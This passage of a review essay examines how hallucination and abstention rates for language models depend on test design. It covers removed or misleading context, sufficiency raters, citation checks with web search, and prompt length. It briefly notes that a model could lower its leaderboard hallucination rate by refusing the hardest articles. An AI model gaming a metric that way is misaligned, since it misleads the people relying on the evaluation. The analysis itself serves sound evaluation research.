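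Wen and colleagues noticed that models tended towards "no" when given random passages, but did not establish why. The prompts may be one reason. The BioASQ instruction was to answer only "yes" or "no", with "Unanswerable" permitted in a separate sentence. The PubmedQA prompt listed "Unanswerable" as one of three answers, and GPT-4o abstained on every answerable PubmedQA question paired with a random passage. Scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers classified yes/no responses by their first words. A reply such as "No, the documents do not mention this" could have counted as "no" rather than as an abstention.

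GPT-3.5 tended to answer "yes" when it was given no passage. Wen and colleagues took some of the BioASQ questions it had answered and reversed a key word, for example changing "decreased" in "Is Apelin usually decreased in diabetes?" to its opposite. The model still answered "yes". It cannot have known the answer to both versions, so some of its correct answers came from this habit. Asking a question in both directions is an easy way to find such cases.

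### Does more instruction tuning bring more abstention?

Wen and colleagues concluded that instruction-tuned models abstain more readily, based partly on a comparison of Llama 2 with Vicuna, which they describe as more heavily instruction-tuned. When they removed the passage, Vicuna switched from answering to abstaining more often than Llama 2 on all four datasets. On QASPER, for example, Vicuna switched on 44.9% of answerable questions and Llama 2 on 20.6%.

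The comparison is weak because both are chat models and their developers trained them on different material, so they differ in more than the amount of tuning. The result also depends on whether one counts switches or abstentions. On SQuAD2, Vicuna switched more often, but Llama 2 abstained on more questions without the passage (59.5% against 49.4%). Llama 2 could switch on fewer questions because it already abstained on 44.7% of them with the passage. Mistral, also instruction-tuned, abstained least of all.

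Later work has tested the claim more directly. Researchers at Meta made some of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench* by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They also examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so the effect of each stage can be seen.

The first stage of the Tülu models' training uses example responses, and the second uses comparisons that mark one response as better than another. Both stages generally improved abstention on questions with false premises, unknown answers and similar problems. But on questions whose supporting text lacked a necessary detail, the Tülu models abstained less than the untuned model, and abstention dropped sharply after the first stage. The Meta team suspects that the training examples contained few questions of this kind. A third stage,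 which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced abstention further. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing part of a problem to solve it.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that instruction tuning did not consistently help on medical questions. The content of the training seems to matter more than the amount. On problems with a missing quantity, a September 2026 study found the effect stated in its title, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Training in reasoning can therefore raise or lower abstention, depending on what it rewards.

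### Missing information in medicine

Removal experiments now often use medical questions, because a confident answer based on an incomplete patient history can do harm. In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing it as an abstention and choosing any other option as a hallucination.

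GPT-4o abstained on 38.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 36.8%, Mistral on 23.8%, GPT-5 on 19.2% and Llama 3 on 15.6%. By the study's formula, the hallucination rate is the remaining share of questions, which is 84.4% for Llama 3 and 80.8% for GPT-5. However, the study reports 79.8% for Llama 3 and therefore names GPT-5 as the worst model. GPT-5 gave wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80% on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

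The researchers left the clinical details in place, so these rates do not show what models do when facts about a patient are missing. A model could work out the correct diagnosis, fail to find it among the options and pick the nearest one. "Insufficient information" would then describe the problem poorly, because only the correct option was missing. This might help explain why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models on the original questions, abstained less than GPT-4o.

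Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had tested newer models a month earlier and examined the two kinds of removal separately. When he deleted the correct option from MedMCQA questions, he offered "None of the other answers is correct", which was true. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong option on 25% to 41% of the questions, about half the rates in the August study. The two studies tested different models, so the lower rates can't be attributed to the option's wording alone.

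Afrasyab then deleted the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models still chose a diagnosis or other definite answer 10% to 20% of the time on MedQA, a set of American licensing questions that usually describe a case, and 86% to 92% of the time on MedMCQA. MedMCQA questions are short and mostly stand alone, so there was little to delete and the models could still answer. Afrasyab therefore calls the high figure an artefact of the dataset, though on its own it could suggest that the models almost never notice missing information.

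The prompt told the models that one option might indicate missing information, so even the MedQA rates are close to a best case. Questions with images show similar variation between datasets. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5's score on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.89 to 67.56 when researchers removed the images, while scores on questions from *JAMA* changed little. Many of the *JAMA* questions could probably be answered from the text alone.

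A more precise method is to remove only the key facts from a question. Machcha and colleagues had a language model identify and remove them from questions in MedQA and in AMBOSS, a private collection. They then tested models on the original and shortened questions, with and without an option to abstain. Adding the option increased the models' uncertainty, measured by the number of answers they rated plausible, far more than removing the facts did. Some of that increase may be automatic, since the option adds one more possible answer.

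People then checked a sample of the shortened questions and judged that abstaining was right in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, it was right 71.43% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that it rarely abstains without need, but abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages fit a sample of only 49 questions, with 7 abstentions, 5 of them justified. These results are good evidence that the model abstained too rarely, but almost no evidence of how well it chose when to abstain.

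Human checks matter because deleting context often fails to make a prompt unanswerable. In another part of his study, Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations. He examined 33 of the shortened prompts and found that 14 were still answerable and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. A confident reply to either kind may be appropriate. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses a more controlled design for language puzzles, in which each unsolvable puzzle differs from a solvable one by a single deleted example, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour on the two.

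A model should not always abstain when relevant information is removed. Suppose doctors recommend a treatment for any patient who scores at least two points on a list of risk factors, and the known factors already give a patient three. A missing test result that could only add points would not change the recommendation. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models recognise such cases, and criticises earlier tests for assuming that missing information should always lead to abstention.

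### When the model answers correctly from memory

If a model remembers that Marrowby's library opened in 1911, it seems wrong to penalise it for giving the date, since refusing would not help the person asking. This objection is sound for general knowledge, and allowing answers from memory greatly changes the measured hallucination rate. On the 140 BioASQ questions without passages, the percentages that Wen and colleagues report for GPT-4o correspond to 68 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 64 abstentions. The hallucination rate is 5.7% if the model may use its memory, because only the wrong answers count, but the same responses give a rate of 54.3% if it must use only supplied text, because all 76 answers then count.

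Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and left the space for supporting text empty. She counted any answer as a hallucination, even a true one. Under this strict rule, all three models had a hallucination rate of 100% with an ordinary prompt. An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient cut the rate to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 38% for GPT-3.5.

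Hintsanen presents this as a test of whether models abstain, not as a measure of accuracy. In such a test, the fall is informative but the 100% is not, because the ordinary prompt gave the models no reason to withhold what they knew. The scoring also counted a response as an abstention only if it began with the word "abstain", so "I don't know" would have counted as a hallucination.

The objection is weaker when someone needs to know what a particular document contains. A lawyer who asks about the notice period in a contract wants the answer to come from that contract, even if the usual period happens to be the same. One QASPER question is whether "they" evaluated their learned representations separately. Given an extract from the paper, GPT-3.5 answered "No", which was wrong. Without the extract, it answered "Yes", which matched the answer key, although it had no way to identify who "they"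 were. A test that accepts every correct answer would give the model credit for that "Yes".

The objection also does not apply to facts that no model could have learned. In an example from the Meta researchers, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the user has not mentioned. A model that assumes a weight and names a dose might be right by chance, but its answer would still be unsupported.

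## Supplying incomplete, irrelevant or misleading context

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A passage may answer the question, omit the key fact, be irrelevant or be wrong. Test results labelled only "with context" could come from any of these conditions, and models respond to them very differently.

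Marrowby's first public library opened in 1911. A designer who asks for that year could supply at least five kinds of text.

| Supplied text | Kind of context | Right response from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Marrowby's public library opened in 1911." | Complete and true | 1911 |
| "Marrowby's reading room closed in 1908, and its public library moved in 1934." | Incomplete | Abstain |
| An article about steam boilers | Irrelevant | Abstain |
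| "The public library in nearby Tillbrook opened in 1926." | True, but about another town | Abstain |
| "Marrowby's public library opened in 1919." | Complete but false | 1919 |

If the model is also allowed to use its memory, 1911 is correct in every row. The article about boilers is probably the easiest of the unhelpful texts to reject, since models in the SQuAD2 experiment abstained on nearly every question paired with a random passage. The incomplete text is harder to reject because it mentions the right library and contains two dates.

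### What counts as sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate text that answers a question from text that is merely related to it. Under its definition, context is sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. That answer must be definite and of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

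Suppose a model is asked which country Ali lives in and is given the text "Ali lives in Paris." This context is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. This standard is strict, because most people would answer "France" after the first sentence, and most models probably would too.

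Sufficiency differs from entailment, which concerns whether the text supports one particular answer. A text that entails the answer in the key is always sufficient, but a sufficient text may not entail that answer. For example, if two people share a name, the text may give one person's birthplace while the key gives the other's. A sufficient text can also be false, like the one that dates the Marrowby library to 1919.

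Because the definition needs no answer key, a model can apply it to large datasets. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example, then compared its labels with human labels for 115 question-text pairs chosen to be difficult. The model agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs. A model built to detect entailment agreed on 82.6%, even though it had the answer key, and it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient texts.

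The team tested the rater on only 115 cases, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. None of the cases came from HotpotQA or Musique, two of the three datasets the team then used the rater to label. Many questions in these datasets require combining several facts, so the rater may be less accurate on them.

### How models handled insufficient text

The third dataset, FreshQA, contains questions about facts that change, each linked to web pages that people chose for it. The rater found sufficient context most often in FreshQA. It rated 55.4% of the questions in Musique, which comes with its own passages, as lacking sufficient context.

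Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall is desirable, because some of the text answered the question. But the models also answered many questions that the text did not give enough information to answer, and on Musique they gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Gemini's 100% rate probably reflects how it responded to a prompt without text, since it almost certainly knew some of the answers. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

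The models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. Joren and colleagues read through such cases and found several explanations:

- The question had only two or a few possible answers, so a guess was often right. One question asked which of two bands had more members.
- The text supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest. For example, it listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles.
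- The answer required a long chain of reasoning across several lists, which the model completed although the rater had judged the text insufficient.
- The question was ambiguous, and the model guessed the intended meaning.
- The rater or the judge model made a mistake.
- The model already knew the answer from training.

They believe the last explanation accounts for most of the cases. Yet many correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model had also answered correctly without text. That filter cannot rule out every answer from memory, because a model may have memorized an answer but decline to give it without text. Gemini declined every question without text, so the filter removed none of its answers.

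A designer who assumes that every passage contains enough information to answer its question can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 554 of 1,000 questions lack sufficient context, the same share as in Musique. A cautious model that answers the other 446 correctly and abstains on the 554 has an accuracy of 44.6% and gives no wrong answers. A bolder model answers every question, getting 400 of the 446 and 222 of the 554 right. Its accuracy is 62.2%, but the remaining 37.8% of its answers are wrong. If the designer looks only at accuracy, the bolder model ranks well above the cautious one, whose 554 abstentions can be mistaken for failures to understand the passages.

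Reporting results separately for sufficient and insufficient text would show the difference. Making the model abstain whenever the rater finds the text insufficient would also discard the correct answers it gives in those cases, so Joren and colleagues combined the rater's label with the model's stated confidence to decide when it should abstain. This raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset.

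### True statements about something else

A context can be sufficient to answer a question and still be false, so the effect of text that points to a wrong answer has to be tested separately. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of such text. One question asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25 an hour. The correct context states this figure. The out-of-scope context states, truthfully, that the wage was $5.15 on January 1, 1998. The false context gives $5.15 for 1997. Both misleading contexts support the same wrong answer, which the researchers call the lure.

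Each of the 959 questions has five options: the right answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information". The out-of-scope fact concerns a different time, place or entity, such as a second Adams Township in Ohio. The team tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question without context, with each context alone, and with the correct context paired with each misleading one, in both orders.

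Without context, the models chose the right answer for 40% to 53% of the questions. With the correct context alone, they averaged 98.7%. To measure the effect of misleading text, Wang and colleagues looked only at the questions that each model had answered correctly without context. On these, the models chose the lure 29.3% of the time when given the out-of-scope context and 75.4% of the time when given the false context.

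Adding the correct context cut the rate at which models chose the lure to 0.9% with the out-of-scope statement and 21.0% with the false one. The out-of-scope statement is compatible with the correct one, since a wage can differ between years, but the false statement contradicts it. Models chose the lure 38.1% of the time when the false statement came before the correct one and 3.9% of the time when it came after. Both statements followed the question in the prompt, so the first was also nearer to the question, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from that of distance.

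The averages depend heavily on which models and questions the team included. With the out-of-scope context, OLMo 2 chose the lure 72.8% of the time, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. Across groups of questions, the rate ranged from 7.6% for one set about places to 73.6% for entities that share a name, so a designer could get almost any rate in between by changing the mix of questions.

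Some of the models' correct answers without context were also lucky guesses, because four of the five options were substantive answers. Wang and colleagues checked this by reordering the options on 200 questions. Only 62.2% of the initially correct answers were right in all three orders. When only those questions were counted, the lure rate under the original order fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for the out-of-scope context and from 71.1% to 55.3% for the false one. Misleading text still had a large effect, but the headline figures probably overstate how often it overrides something a model knows.

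The researchers also asked the models, in separate prompts, whether the out-of-scope context applied to the question. The models correctly said that it did not in 62.4% of cases. When a model wrongly judged the context applicable, it chose the lure 66.1% of the time, compared with 20.3% when it judged correctly. Failing to notice the mismatch therefore explains many of the errors, but not all.

### An instruction to rely on the context

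Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter prompt, which they call a context-faithful instruction. It told the models to answer only from context that applied to the question, not to correct claims in that context, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory. The table shows how the right response under this instruction depends on the context.

| Context | Response that follows the instruction | Original prompt | With the instruction |
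|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Out-of-scope | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | Lure | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct and out-of-scope | Right answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct and false | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

With the out-of-scope context alone, the instruction roughly halved the lure rate, from 29.3% to 15.1%. The share of right answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models stopped answering from memory. Reporting only one of these figures would give a misleading picture of the instruction's effect. The instruction also led to fewer right answers when the correct context was present, which is harder to justify.

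### Passages with a planted error

The single short claims in MisleadQA simplify the problem, since a search program usually returns several passages of ordinary prose. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave Wikipedia passages to three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and half from HotpotQA.

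For the misleading condition, a program replaced the answer in a correct passage with a similar but wrong name, date or number. One passage identified Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the program changed her name to Anne Archer. The program could make a clean replacement for only 532 of the questions. The model received the altered passage with four others that were related to the question but did not contain the answer. In the missing-evidence condition, all five passages were related but lacked the answer.

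Setiawan tested three prompts and two additional checks. In the first check, the model answered again without the passages, and the system abstained if the two answers conflicted. In the second, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer the original model gave from memory. Both checks accepted the original answer if the model was unsure without the passages. The table averages results over the three models and two datasets.

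| Prompt or check | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason first about whether it is sufficient | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Look for passages that contradict that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

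When the evidence was missing and the prompt told the models they could abstain, each answered no more than 1% of the time. A misleading passage raised this rate to between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and dataset. The two checks greatly reduced how often the models answered when given a misleading passage, but also made them decline many questions they could have answered from a correct one.

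Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers in the misleading condition, excluding abstentions. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. The models received 7,980 misleading prompts, so they repeated the planted error in about 18% of them. Under the second prompt alone, 63% of answers repeated it.

When given misleading passages, the models answered far less often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that replacing a name often breaks the chain of facts that a HotpotQA question depends on, which makes the passage look suspicious. A simpler possible explanation is that the models abstained because half the evidence was missing. HotpotQA questions normally need two correct passages, but the misleading condition supplied one altered passage and four that lacked the answer. The Natural Questions results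 are therefore a better measure of how models treat a false passage.

### When following a false passage is an error

A model that is given only the false statement about Nebraska and follows the context-faithful instruction should answer $5.15. Wang and colleagues still classified this answer as the lure, because they scored every response against the facts. Whether it is a hallucination depends on whether the context or the facts take precedence.

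Setiawan used a different rule and counted any answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even a correct one. All the prompts told the models to answer using only the supplied context. A model that follows this instruction has little basis for detecting the error in a fluent passage where only a name is wrong. It could detect the error from memory, but the models answered just 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages, so for most questions they had no reliable knowledge to check the passage against.

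The high answer rates show that telling a small model to abstain gives little protection when a source is wrong, which is useful for anyone running a retrieval system to know. The rates are weaker evidence that the models hallucinate, since a careful person with the same passages and no outside knowledge would often give the same answers.

Calling it an error is easier to justify when the model can detect the problem. In MisleadQA, a model given both the correct and the false statement about Nebraska can detect that they conflict, so choosing $5.15 without comment is a poor response under either rule. The most helpful reply would probably report both figures, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that.

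The correct answer also depends on the purpose of the question. The lawyer asking about a notice period needs to know what the contract says, even if it contains a mistake. But a patient who asks for the highest safe dose of a medicine needs the true dose, and repeating a misprint from a leaflet could harm them. A designer can test either case if the prompt makes clear which source to trust and the grader applies the same rule.

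### Web search as supplied context

Web search also adds text to the prompt, but the model chooses what to search for. It removes most errors on short questions with easily found answers, such as those in SimpleQA Verified. On three tests of longer answers, OpenAI reported hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for its models with browsing. Its companion chart shows rates between 0.8% and 37.7% without browsing, but includes two more models.

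*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a test that remains difficult even when models can use search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question that fits the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

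In the first three subjects, an automatic judge extracts claims with their citations, looks up the sources and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support what the model wrote. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA only allows questions whose answers don't change over time. A judge that only checked whether the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

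For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented software package, an invented function or a similar error. The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
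| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 with search, but a higher one without it. These averages are hard to interpret on their own because they combine rates measured per claim with rates measured per response. Search appears to have made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Claude slightly worse at programming, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Wang and colleagues used to screen their questions for mistakes.

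The rates without search are high partly because the model must cite sources from memory. A true statement with an invented citation counts as a hallucination, even though it would be marked correct on a test like SimpleQA. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty citation from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Claims that the source did not support remained much more common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Claude.

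Incomplete context may explain much of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, read a short description of it and guess the details. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which they think probably accounts for the difference in their rates. If so, Claude's lower rate partly reflects its choice of easier sources to read, and does not show that it would represent the same research paper more accurately.

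In a conversation, a model's earlier answers also become part of its context. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models build on their own mistakes. The repeated references support this, but the questions also change from turn to turn. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. Replacing a wrong first answer with a correct one and keeping the later questions the same would show how much of the rise comes from the earlier mistake.

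## Limits on the length of the prompt

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Test designers often set a lower limit to save money or to include models with small windows. How they fit prompts within this limit affects the measured hallucination rate.

Suppose a 300-page history of Marrowby gives the opening year of the public library, 1911, on page 200. If a test designer supplies only the first 150 pages, the answer is missing, which tends to raise the hallucination rate. Supplying only the two pages about the library makes the answer easier to find, which tends to lower the rate. Leaving the book out because it is too long also tends to lower the rate, and the designer learns nothing about how models handle long documents.

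### When the limit cuts out the answer

If *f* is the share of questions whose text is still sufficient after shortening, then

measured error = *f* × (error with sufficient text) + (1 − *f*) × (error with insufficient text).

Suppose a model answers wrongly 5% of the time when the prompt contains enough text to answer the question and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If 90% of the questions have enough text, the measured error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If a tighter limit on prompt length lowers that share to 60%, the same model's measured error rate more than doubles, to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%.

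Joren and colleagues kept the first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens of the text for each question and had a model judge whether that was enough to answer it. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, and raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference, so they settled on 6,000. About 77% of the FreshQA questions had sufficient text, compared with about 45% for Musique and 44% for HotpotQA.

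Most of the insufficient text in Musique and HotpotQA therefore probably never contained the full answer, so a longer limit would not have supplied it. The choice of questions can matter more than the limit. HotpotQA has separate sets of questions for training models and for checking them during development. Joren and colleagues used the development set, where they found sufficient text for only 44% of questions, compared with over 88% in the training set. For the model in the example, switching from the training set to the development set would raise the measured error from about 9% to about 25%.

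The amount of information that fits within a token limit depends on the text's layout and on the model. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote the same invented facts in four layouts, including plain text and tables. The other layouts took 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text, so about 18% to 27% less material would fit within a fixed limit. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Eliav had to allow for actual counts between 1.1 and 1.6 times the estimate, depending on the provider.

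Where the text is cut also matters. Joren and colleagues kept sentences and tables whole where possible, and repeated the column headings when they had to split a large table. Splitting a table without repeating its headings could leave a column of figures unexplained.

The formula simplifies by treating the two error rates as fixed. Removing text may make the remaining evidence easier to use. But if the answer is removed, the remaining text still discusses the subject and may mislead a model more than no text would. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The higher figure appears to cover only the questions whose context was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, which could explain part of the rise.

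A limit can also change which model has the lower error rate, because some models depend more than others on having sufficient text. On the 115 difficult questions that people had labelled for Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered wrongly 3.2% of the time with sufficient text and 36.5% without it. GPT-4o's rates were 12.7% and 15.4%. By the formula, Claude has the lower error rate when 90% of questions have sufficient text (6.5% against 13.0%), but GPT-4o does when only 60% have it (13.8% against 16.5%). The order reverses at about 69%. These rates come from small numbers (with sufficient text, for example, Claude gave 2 wrong answers and GPT-4o gave 8), so they show how a reversal can happen but are a poor basis for ranking the two models.

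### When long documents enter the test

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard grades summaries with an automatic detector. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents used in the test with a set that includes much longer ones. The old test used 1,000 short documents, mainly CNN and Daily Mail news stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The new one has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens.

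| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,000 | Over 7,700 |
| Length | Short | 50 to 24,000 words |
| Subjects | Mainly news | Ten, including law, medicine and finance |
| Detector version | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | Over 10% |

The lowest rate on the old leaderboard comes from a copy on Ecosyste.ms dated 12 August 2025. The range of lengths and the newer detector version come from DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, which describes the test as it stood in May 2026.

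The order of the models changed too. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B was first in the August copy, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the new leaderboard opened, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was first, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had rates above 10%, like GPT-5, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was outside the top 25 with a rate of 13.6%. The order changed partly because Vectara added new models and dropped ones that it thought few people still used.

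Longer articles are only one possible reason for the higher rates. About half of the new articles are deliberately complex, such as a page from the technical manual for an electronic device. Vectara also rewrote the prompt, instructing models to use only the passage and to keep each summary to no more than 20% of the article's length. A 24,000-word article therefore allows a summary of up to 4,800 words, whereas the leading models' summaries on the old leaderboard averaged roughly 60 to 90 words. With longer summaries, the share that contain an error can rise even if the models make no more errors per statement.

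The new prompt also gives models a set phrase for declining when they cannot summarise a text. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the hardest articles. To limit this, the company restricted its top 25 list to models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

Comparing articles within the new test keeps the prompt and detector the same. Vectara divided the articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. But rates were also higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and longer articles may more often be complex. Comparing long and short articles with the same subject and complexity would help isolate the effect of length. The detector may also be less reliable on long articles.

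A model's hallucination rate can change greatly with the test material and grading. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which covers Vectara's old leaderboard and a newer one, introduces a judge model that uses examples of hallucinations labelled by people. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on the old leaderboard and 12.5% in the results in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

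Vectara sells the detector it uses for the leaderboard, and its announcement ends by recommending the detector and a product that corrects hallucinations. The company therefore benefits if hallucination looks like a continuing problem, and outsiders cannot fully check the results because the articles are private. Vectara also had a good technical reason to change the test, because the leading models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart.

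### Invented answers at three lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used the same method, called RIKER, to test models at three prompt lengths. A program fills a database with invented facts and then uses templates to write documents from them. The correct answer to every question is known, and a model cannot have memorized the facts in training.

The fabrication rate is the share of questions about absent facts that a model gets wrong. These questions ask about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document omits.

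Roig tested 35 open-weight models with prompts of 32,000 tokens, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000, leaving out models that did not support the longer prompts. The lowest fabrication rates at the three lengths were 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25%, but the last figure comes from a different model than the first two. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths and was not tested at 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate at that length, and its rate at 32,000 tokens was already 7.04%. None of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens was tested at 200,000.

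A fair comparison uses only the 11 models that took all three tests. For each length, the table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate across four settings for randomness in token choice, so rates in ordinary use would probably be somewhat higher.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
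| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed | 23.3% | 21.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.1% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| Average | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

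Increasing the prompt length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raised the average hallucination rate by only 3 percentage points. Increasing it to 200,000 added another 12.5 points, and every model had a higher rate at that length than at 32,000. GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for more than half of the total rise. Without them, the average goes from 26.3% at 32,000 tokens to 34.8% at 200,000. Among the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 and fell for 7.

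These results still do not isolate the effect of length. A longer prompt contains more documents, and so more names and details that a model could confuse with the missing one. An invented answer might be caused by the prompt's length or by a similar entry elsewhere in it.

The same data show why a test of long documents needs questions about absent facts. With 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each correctly answered about nine in ten questions about a single document, but Llama's fabrication rate was 49.5% and GLM's was 3.4%. If Roig had asked only answerable questions, the two models would have looked similarly reliable. An earlier RIKER study of 33 models, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), also found that finding facts and avoiding inventing them are distinct abilities.

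Long prompts also made some models more likely to repeat themselves until they reached the limit on answer length. With 128,000-token prompts, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of responses when token choice was least random and 2% when it was most random. Many designers choose the least random setting so that results are repeatable. With long prompts, they need to state how they count responses that the limit cut off.

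### Separating length from what fills the prompt

Padding a short problem with irrelevant text lengthens the prompt without changing the information needed to solve it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this with problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They put the facts at the start, the question at the end and essays in between. As a separate check, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

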